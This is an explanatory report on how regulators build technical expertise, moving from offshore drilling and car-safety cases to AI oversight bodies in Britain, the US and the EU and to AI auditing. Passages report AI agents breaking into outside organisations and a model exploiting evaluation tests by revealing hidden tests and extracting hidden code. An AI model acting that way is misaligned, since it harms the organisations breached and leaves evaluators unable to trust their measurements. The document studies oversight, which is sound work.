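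### Offshore drilling before and after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven people, and the Macondo well beneath it began to leak oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The well lay under about 5,000 feet of water and ran a further 13,000 feet below the seabed. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, was responsible for regulating the drilling. It also leased out the seabed and collected the government's income from oil and gas, so it had reasons to welcome more drilling.

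The industry had moved into deep water over several decades. Offshore leasing had nearly tripled since 1982 while the agency's regulatory staff had fallen by a third, according to a news summary republished by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The Gulf had 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities.

The Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), an internal review, drew on interviews with more than 140 of the agency's employees and a survey of nearly 400. It found that inspectors started and continued their jobs without any standard training, test or certificate. In the New Orleans district, requests to modify a drilling permit rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, and the Gulf offices did not have enough engineers to review such requests properly. Some companies telephoned one district office after another until they found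 an engineer who would approve their plans. Engineers on call at night had to answer requests without access to the permit database.

The president also appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, said that regulators had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology, as Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reported. The commission added that the industry's structure had changed too. Oil companies had handed much of the work to specialised contractors, but the agency still directed its oversight at the company that held the lease, which no longer carried out many of the activities on which the well's safety depended.

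The rules also left gaps that more inspectors would not have closed. According to *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, 2012), no regulator had to examine the results of critical tests before work on the well continued. The National Commission thought the lack of money had political causes, writing that industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support stronger regulation (reproduced in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure*, 2011). But it concluded that even with money and support, MMS would have lacked people who could enforce better rules.

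This became obvious while BP was trying to stop the leak. The agency had at most four or five employees in Houston to oversee the company's engineers, according to a commission staff paper described in Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill*. One worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of his daily meetings. Another employee estimated that the industry had ten times the agency's expertise in this kind of work. The government then brought in scientists and engineers from outside the agency, who took a crash course in petroleum engineering and within weeks could challenge BP's plans. These capable outsiders could learn enough to oversee a single well in an emergency, but they could not take over the routine inspection of thousands of facilities.

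The secretary of the interior abolished the Minerals Management Service on 18 June 2010, less than two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. A temporary bureau took over its work until October 2011, when the department split it into one bureau for leasing and another for safety, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). Building up the staff took longer. By 2016 BSEE's National Offshore Training Program offered more than 30 courses for inspectors and more than 50 for engineers, and that year the bureau issued its main new rule on keeping wells under control. The number of courses shows that the bureau took training seriously, but not how well its inspectors could judge a deepwater well. Congress's auditors reported in 2016 that the bureau's restructuring had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

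Pay was one obstacle. Bob Graham, the commission's other co-chairman, said that regulators had been "consistently outmatched", and the commission wanted salaries high enough to attract first-rate technical staff (KUNC, *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched*, 2011). Recruiting petroleum engineers is harder for an agency than changing its name and legal structure, because it has to compete with oil companies for them.

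### Car electronics and the engineers borrowed from NASA

In older cars, a cable connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle, which controls how much air reaches the engine. By the 2000s most manufacturers had replaced the cable with sensors, wiring and software, so a computer controlled how far the throttle opened when the driver pressed the pedal.

In August 2009 a Toyota-made Lexus sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four people. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates car defects, had received many other complaints about Toyotas that accelerated unexpectedly. It blamed floor mats that could trap the accelerator and pedals that could stick, and Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States. Members of Congress asked how NHTSA could rule out the electronics when it had so few people who understood them.

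In the spring of 2010 NHTSA asked NASA to help investigate Toyota's electronic throttles. NASA's engineers had long experience of software that must not fail, but no particular knowledge of cars. Over ten months they studied Toyota's circuits and more than 280,000 lines of its code, while other specialists exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation to see whether it would disturb the throttle. In February 2011 NASA reported finding no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to cause a dangerous high-speed incident. It also warned that the system was too complex for anyone to prove that its electronics could never cause one. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, left out this caution when he announced that electronics were not to blame.

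In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert, who had studied the code for longer than NASA had, testified that its flaws could cause unintended acceleration. The verdict did not settle the engineering question, but it showed that the experts borrowed from NASA had not settled it either. When those experts returned to their own jobs, they took most of what they had learned about Toyota's software with them.

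In January 2012 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, judged that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation, but was troubled that the agency could not answer public concerns about electronics convincingly. The committee thought it unrealistic for NHTSA to employ specialists in every kind of car electronics, so it recommended a standing panel of outside experts on software and electronics. It also recommended a thorough review of the skills that the agency's defect investigators would need. The committee thus accepted that a regulator will always know less than the manufacturers, but the regulator still needs enough knowledge of its own to decide when to call the panel and what to ask it.

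NHTSA also failed to identify a defect in some General Motors cars. The ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the air bags. NHTSA staff noticed a pattern of air bags that failed to open and proposed an investigation in 2007, but the agency decided against it. General Motors did not begin its recall until February 2014. The following year, NHTSA acknowledged that its investigators had not properly understood how the air bags worked with the rest of the car. Air bags and ignition switches were both familiar parts, but the investigators did not know how they were connected, and the year NASA later spent studying throttles did not reveal the connection.

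### How long did it take?

The times in this table do not all measure the same thing. A new law or organisation has a clear date, but there is no clear date on which an agency's staff become competent.

| Regulator | What exposed the gap | Main remedy | Time taken | What remained undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, aircraft | Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019 | Outside reviews and tighter control of delegation | 21 months from the second crash to a new law | Reliable supervision of Boeing, still in doubt in 2024 |
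| FDA, medicines | A backlog that companies and patients could see | Industry fees to pay for reviewers | 8 years to add about 1,070 staff to drug reviews | Safety monitoring after approval, and staff in other parts of the agency |
| Minerals Management Service, offshore drilling | The explosion and oil spill of 2010 | Separate agencies for leasing and safety, then training | 2 months to abolish the old agency, about 6 years to a broad training programme | Long-standing weaknesses in oversight, according to auditors in 2016 |
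| NHTSA, car electronics | A fatal crash and drivers' complaints | Engineers borrowed from NASA | 10 months for the inquiry | Permanent expertise in how a car's systems interact |

Governments reorganised agencies and borrowed experts within months, but building a larger or better-trained permanent staff took six to eight years in the two cases with usable figures. The FDA probably had the easiest task, since it needed more people with skills its staff already had, and the industry was willing to pay for them. The other three agencies also had to work out which skills they lacked.

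These cases don't show how often regulators fail. Three are well documented because people died, and a regulator that adapts before anything goes wrong rarely attracts an official inquiry. The certification system that approved the MAX had an excellent record before the crashes. In his letter to the FAA, the panel's chairman noted that American airlines had lost only one passenger to an accident in more than ten years. All four agencies also belong to the US government, with its pay scales and annual budget struggles.

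Disasters may also distort the rebuilding times. After a disaster, a regulator has public attention and often new money, and companies find it harder to resist reform. An agency building the same expertise without a disaster might take longer. But some of the delay came from investigations and lawsuits that an agency acting early would have avoided.

The more serious problem with applying these timelines to AI is that most of the earlier technologies changed slowly. The MAX took almost five years to certify and was based on a design from the 1960s. Deepwater drilling developed over decades, and an FDA reviewer who joined in 1992 could still use much of their training in 2000. If overseers had begun an inquiry as long as NASA's when Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, they would not have finished until April 2027, months after its successor, Mythos 5.2, came out.

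## How much AI expertise have governments built since 2023?

Accidents or backlogs forced most of the earlier regulators to rebuild their expertise, but governments began hiring AI specialists before any comparable accident. In 2023 and 2024, Britain, the United States and the EU each created a body to study or oversee frontier AI. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI test models, while the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act. The table compares the three bodies as of late 2026, unless it gives another date.

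| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Very few | Most of the roughly 40 people in its safety unit |
| Budget | £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised | $10 million a year | €46.5 million, a figure from 2025 |
| Pay | Up to £240,000 for the top research job | Federal pay rules | About $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, with little tax |
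| Hiring | Exceptions to open competition, and almost any nationality for technical jobs | Federal hiring rules | EU citizens only, after a process of several months |
| Legal power over developers | None | None of its own | Can demand documents, evaluate models and order changes, backed by fines |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, and interrupted in 2026 | Voluntary, through agreements with developers | Legally disputed |
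| Leadership | Several senior posts changed hands in 2026 | No permanent director | Important posts stayed vacant for long periods |

The UK's AISI has the most specialists, far more than the EU's AI Office, but unlike the AI Office, which has strong powers, it has no legal power over developers. CAISI has little money, but it is part of the US government, which has legal authority over most leading developers.

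### How Britain hired so quickly

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a small team called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government launched it at an international summit in November 2023. It started with £100 million. By August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By mid-2026 AISI listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The computing power matters because AISI's own experiments showed that tests run with too little of it can miss what a model can do.

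British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in a fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which regulates their recruitment, can allow temporary exceptions. Its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field in which the government struggles to recruit. With the Commission's agreement, ministers can bring in specialists for up to two years without a competition, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025).

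AISI used these exceptions to fill senior technical jobs. In April 2025 its department reported appointing a head of testing for 24 months, and five days later it reported appointing a head of alignment, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025). The institute had approached the regulator in 2024 because it wanted to hire some of the most sought-after people in their fields, who had firm expectations about how an employer would recruit them, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

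Some appointments are also temporary. The exception for the head of testing expires around April 2027. Unless AISI finds a way to keep such people, it could lose knowledge, as the US car-safety agency did when its engineers on loan from NASA left.

The AI Security Institute also adapted its interviews. It says candidates for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. Candidates for other jobs don't have to use the rigid answer formats common in government interviews. Those formats can favor people who know how the civil service conducts interviews, whether or not they know much about AI.

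AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some posts also require security vetting, which can exclude recent arrivals. The middle levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires at least ten.

AISI pays specialists an allowance on top of their basic salary. In June 2026 it advertised for a chief research officer at £230,000 to £240,000 a year (AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*) and for a director to run the institute at £100,000 to £162,500 (AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*). The salary for a strategy lead, a non-technical job, was £54,415. The chief research officer's salary is worth about $310,000 to $320,000 at the exchange rate of autumn 2026. That is more than the starting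 pay of OpenAI's software engineers in 2025, which was about $238,000, but about a quarter of what its best-paid engineers could earn. AISI still relies on people who will accept less money to do this work in government.

Another British unit had much more trouble hiring. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for civil servants and has no oversight role, also dates from November 2023 and belonged to the same department. Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the unit spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. The department attributed most of the underspend to recruitment delays. In June 2025 the unit had 46 of the 70 employees ministers had promised.

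The incubator's average salary was £67,300, almost twice the civil service median, and its recent job advertisements had attracted nearly 250 applications, so much of the difficulty probably lay in choosing candidates and getting them into their jobs. The department denied having hiring problems and said that finding the best people takes time. The comparison suggests that AISI's exceptions helped, but AISI also had more money, better-paid senior jobs and a more famous mission, any of which could explain part of the difference.

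### What AISI cannot require

AISI relies on developers to share their models voluntarily, because it has no legal power to compel them and would need new legislation to get that power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but also describe how easily it can lose access to them.

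In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The administration wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters report (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then dropped its request (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026), and AISI regained access after 17 days. During those 17 days AISI had the same staff, budget and computers, but it could not count on seeing the most important new models before the public did.

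Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), also raised a possible route to regulatory capture. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds AI research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

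AISI's leadership also changed during 2026, even as the institute grew steadily. An interim director was in charge in June, and by the end of November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were signing as directors (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist in June but had left that post by November. Leung's new role should preserve some of her knowledge, but within about five months two of the main technical leaders had left their posts at an institute less than three years old.

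In October the UK government promised AISI another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This equals nearly two years of AISI's existing funding, but how much it adds to the annual budget depends on how long it has to last. The money can pay for staff and computing, but it does not oblige any developer to share a model.

### The American centre under three names

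The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and leading developers agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration has since renamed it twice, dropping the word "safety" the first time.

The centre's leadership changed even more often. According to ABC News, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has been acting director since then.

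Several officials can now claim authority over the centre's work. WHTC's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a Reuters report based on The Information, says the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited the president's science adviser and the national cyber director to help manage the centre. That was in about April, the month the first director was dismissed. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the cyber director. That same month, Trump made his director of national intelligence responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government.

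A White House official said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. The argument is reasonable, since Polaroid's digital specialists failed partly because they had no influence over the managers who made the decisions. The move might also bring the centre more prominence and money. But it cannot easily dispel critics' fear of political influence while the centre publishes no reports on models, because without them outsiders can't tell whether politics has affected the results. Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped.

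The centre's budget of $10 million a year would limit it even under stable leadership. If each employee cost $250,000, including benefits and office space, it could employ 40 people and would have nothing left for computing. Yet the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which suggests that a small team can do a lot when developers cooperate. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

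### Pre-release access and the June export controls

The American government has gained more influence over frontier AI by pressuring developers than by building up its testing centre. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed within two weeks.

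The two measures require different kinds of expertise. Officials who receive a model 30 days before release need testers who can find its most dangerous abilities in that time. The deadline could encourage rushed judgements like those critics found at the FDA. An export-control order needs lawyers and a political decision. The government can issue one without a full evaluation, but it would have to understand the model to know whether the order was justified. CAISI's known part in the dispute was to test Anthropic's safeguards, and its favourable findings are public mainly because Anthropic reported them.

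Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by July the administration was also choosing which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users of their cybersecurity models themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, but that distinction may matter little to a developer that has just seen Anthropic withdraw two models.

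In September, after more reports of AI agents escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. CAISI would be an obvious choice for that job, but it would need to be much larger.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU gave its AI Office legal powers before it had the staff to use them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how these powers escalate. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the office demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other information from any maker of a general-purpose model. If the answers are insufficient, or if a panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The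 developer must then give the evaluators access, including to source code if they ask for it.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act goes furthest, allowing the European Commission to make a developer comply with its obligations or reduce a serious risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Officials can first hold a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to change its practices, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. This can save years of litigation, but officials need enough expertise to judge whether the promised change would reduce the risk.

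The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act also applies the 3 per cent limit to companies that ignore a request for information, although Christoph gives their limit as 1 per cent.

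These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, although the EU had postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for the makers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (Euractiv) reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They went to more than thirty companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

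Three weeks is quick for a new enforcement body. The European Commission took a few months to open its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and none of those early cases led to a fine within a year. But the officials who enforced that law had more colleagues and years of experience in competition cases. The AI Office has no comparable past cases to draw on.

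The security incidents of summer 2026 soon tested the EU's new powers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get their models under control and mentioned recalls as a last resort. The AI Office also questioned OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It had decided that the documents both companies volunteered were not enough, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

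Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers accidents that happen while a company is testing a model, because the Act has an exemption for testing before release. The AI Office may therefore lack clear authority over these accidents, even though it has the power to recall a model.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. That question is a good sign, because the officials who asked it were following technical research as well as the news. Checking the answers will be more difficult. Civil society organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding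 obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

### How many people enforce the AI Act?

Reports in 2026 gave very different figures for the AI Office's staff, mostly because they counted different groups. Before the new powers took effect, commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the whole office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

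The figure of 71 covers two units. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, one handles regulation and compliance, while the other, the safety unit, examines how the makers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the safety unit has 36 people, slightly fewer than Virkkunen did. Departures or different rules about whom to count could explain the gap. Subtracting either figure from 71 leaves roughly 30 to 35 people in the compliance unit.

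The Associated Press gave a fourth figure on 31 July, reporting that the AI Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The Commission was then advertising about 40 contract posts in the two units, with an application deadline of 8 September according to Nair. It expects the posts to become available during 2027. The 38 people are probably either these future recruits or the existing safety unit, so adding them to the other figures would count the same jobs twice.

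If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. The research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued for at least 200 in the two units. Nobody has a reliable formula for the right number, but the first round of requests gives an idea of the workload. The units have 71 people for more than thirty companies, or about two per company to cover the law, the technology and any incidents.

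Voss was still dissatisfied in autumn 2026, complaining that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-changing technology, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement and that the office was still acquiring the technical knowledge it needed. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, but Voss belongs to the same party as the Commission's president and so had little partisan reason to attack the Commission.

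### Why the EU hires slowly

In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that the AI Office was having trouble hiring. Salaries in the office's recent job advertisements ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said this would be good pay in almost any other sector but could not compete with what AI specialists earn. Leading developers often pay their technical staff millions. The pay discouraged some candidates, but the safety unit had still attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI.

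Commission staff must be EU citizens, so the AI Office has to turn away Indian or American engineers whom AISI can hire. Officials also feel pressure to keep a balance between the 27 nationalities, although this is probably a political preference and not a formal rule. Siddhi Pal, who studies AI talent at the think tank Interface, said that Europe has few AI specialists to begin with. Many of them move to the United States for better pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

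Hiring also takes several months, and Uuk told Transformer that some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited. The delays affected leadership too. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford only around the end of July 2026. The safety unit also lacked a head in autumn 2025.

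The office also missed its own target. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Several months into 2026, Virkkunen put the total at just over 140. Departures may have offset some of the hiring, as at least two staff had moved to AISI in 2025.

The Commission can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in 2026. The panel gives the office access to specialists who would not take a full-time job in Brussels, but the office's staff must know when to consult them, as with the panel proposed for NHTSA.

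### Sector regulators and other countries

Far less expertise has reached the regulators that oversee particular industries. In February 2024 the British government promised £10 million to help all its regulators develop AI skills, less than a sixth of what AISI receives in a year. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Cybersecurity specialists can make good use of such a model because they already know what an attack looks like, which is the kind of related knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal thought an organisation needs. Food and transport regulators have much less of this knowledge. If a specialist body such as AISI discovers something relevant to hospitals or power stations, the responsible agency still needs staff who understand the finding and know how to act on it.

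Japan took an approach similar to Britain's. It opened its own AI Safety Institute in February 2024, and its 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and contains no fines for developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count Japan among ten countries that have set up institutes like AISI, often with British help. Japan also belongs to a network with the EU, the United States, Britain and South Korea that is developing common approaches to evaluating models. Small institutes can save time by adopting methods that others have tested, and several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. But institutes that share a tool also share its weaknesses, and if they all set the same low limit on a test, they will all underestimate what the model can do.

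### How fast did governments hire, and whom?

AISI employed about 250 people 21 months after its launch, or roughly 140 hires a year. The FDA added about 134 people a year to its drug reviews in the 1990s, but it was expanding an established profession with money from industry, whereas AISI was competing for some of the most expensive workers in the world. A government can therefore build a capable specialist team in under two years if it relaxes its hiring rules and pays for one. The EU took about two years to assemble a safety unit of around 40, and the American centre had lost more leaders than it had gained in 2026.

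Even AISI seems to be growing slowly compared with how fast the models are improving. Its rounded figures suggest that it went from about 90 technical staff in August 2025 to a little over 100 in June 2026. In the summer of 2026 alone, AI agents from two developers broke into outside organisations, and AISI found that its usual test budgets were too small to reveal much of what new models could do.

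Adding up staff across countries also exaggerates the growth in expertise, because some hires only move specialists from one institution to another. Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI in London for the AI Office's safety unit in Brussels, and two people later moved from the AI Office to AISI. Counts of technical staff combine people with different skills, such as network security experts and researchers who have trained large models, who can't easily do each other's work.

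Staff numbers also don't show whether anyone will act on what the staff find. AISI's researchers can publish a worrying result but then have to persuade a developer or a minister to respond, whereas the AI Office's smaller team can demand an answer and threaten a fine. Published work is better evidence of ability than staff numbers, since other researchers can examine the methods and repeat some of the tests. AISI still publishes regularly. CAISSI's testers may be equally skilled, but while its reports remain unpublished, the public has to rely on the government's assurance.

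## Can auditors and independent evaluators judge frontier AI?

Where governments publish little about the models they test, the public has to rely more on outside auditors and evaluators. How much they can find out depends on what they check, and people use "audit" for three quite different kinds of work.

### Three checks that share a name

An auditor can check how a company manages its AI work, whether a particular claim by the company is true, or how a model behaves.

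| What the auditor checks | Typical question | Expertise needed | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The management system | Does the company have a process for assessing risks, and do its staff follow it? | Interviewing staff, reading records, knowing the standard | Whether the company judged the risks correctly |
| A claim | Did the company test the version it released, as it says? | Cross-checking evidence, and enough technical knowledge to notice what is missing | Anything the company did not claim |
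| A model's behaviour | Can the model break into a protected server? | Designing tests, drawing out abilities, reading transcripts | What the model would do with more computing power, with other tools or outside a test |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers a company's management system for AI. The company must assign responsibility for its AI work, assess the risks, keep records and correct the problems it finds. An experienced auditor of quality or information security can learn to check this fairly quickly, because other management standards use the same method. A certificate under this standard does not cover any particular model, unlike the product certificates that notified bodies issue. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. That was evidence of an orderly process for judging risks, but staff can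 follow such a process faithfully and still misjudge the risks, as Kasper's engineers probably did.

Checking a claim takes more technical knowledge. Suppose a developer says that its model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. An auditor would want to know, among other things, whether the testers had removed the model's safeguards and how much computing power they gave it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a real example, a review of Anthropic's own assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models.

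Scores on tests of behaviour may depend heavily on the testers' choices, even though such tests can look more objective. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to estimate the longest task the model could complete, measured by how long the task would take a human. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR caught Sol exploiting the tests more often than any public model it had run in the same setup. Sol sometimes submitted unfinished work to reveal hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of the three figures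 reliable.

Evaluators can test a model and also check its developer's claims. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it also asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An AI review of the model's reasoning also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. But OpenAI supplied the checklist answers, so their reliability depended on the company's honesty and its knowledge of its own model.

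### What accounting firms bring, and what they lack

Accounting firms have long checked claims made by the companies that pay them, and they work under strict rules. In the United States, many of these rules date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. A firm may not sell most kinds of consulting to a listed company it audits, and the partner in charge must step aside after five years. The firm must keep its working papers for seven years, and a public board inspects its audits. Investors can also sue a careless auditor. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, went out of business after losing its clients.

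Evaluators of frontier AI have no comparable binding rules and mostly decide for themselves which conflicts of interest to avoid and which records to keep. An accounting firm examining a model would record which version it examined, what evidence the developer supplied and who decided that a problem was too small to report, so another expert could retrace the work.

However, accountants have no special skill at drawing out a model's abilities, and no equivalent of accounting standards to guide them. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed rules, such as those on what counts as revenue, and follows conventions on how large an error must be to matter. AI developers and governments have not agreed how large a gap in a model's safeguards must be to matter, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Sampling also works less well for AI models. An auditor can check a few hundred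 invoices and estimate the error rate in the rest, but a model might behave well in thousands of conversations and then do something disastrous in the next one.

An accounting firm can hire AI specialists, but the partner who signs the opinion must understand their work well enough to challenge a client. Commercial ties are another difficulty. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would provide Anthropic's Claude to its roughly 470,000 employees. Even where rules allow such ties, a firm that sells or depends on a developer's products would struggle to convince outsiders that it can judge those products impartially.

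Strict rules have not prevented serious audit failures. When the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, €1.9 billion that should have been in its bank accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for years. Checking whether money is in a bank account is much simpler than judging whether an AI model is dangerous.

### New York's audit law for hiring software

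Much of a financial auditor's power comes from laws that make audits compulsory. In 2021, New York's city council passed a similar law, Local Law 144, for software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. It took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study of employers' response, it was the first law anywhere to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

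An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor's main task is a short calculation:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the group selected most often

If the software accepts 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the software.

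The law's calculation covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes two problems the calculation would miss. In one, a tutoring company settled a federal case over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. In the other, a reporter answered an interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for her English. Software can also pass with a perfect ratio even if it is useless at picking good employees.

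The arithmetic is easy, but finding out whether employers obey the law has proved much harder. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, or fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13. These counts don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it applies only when software substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does so. An employer with no published audit may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which is where the study's title comes from.

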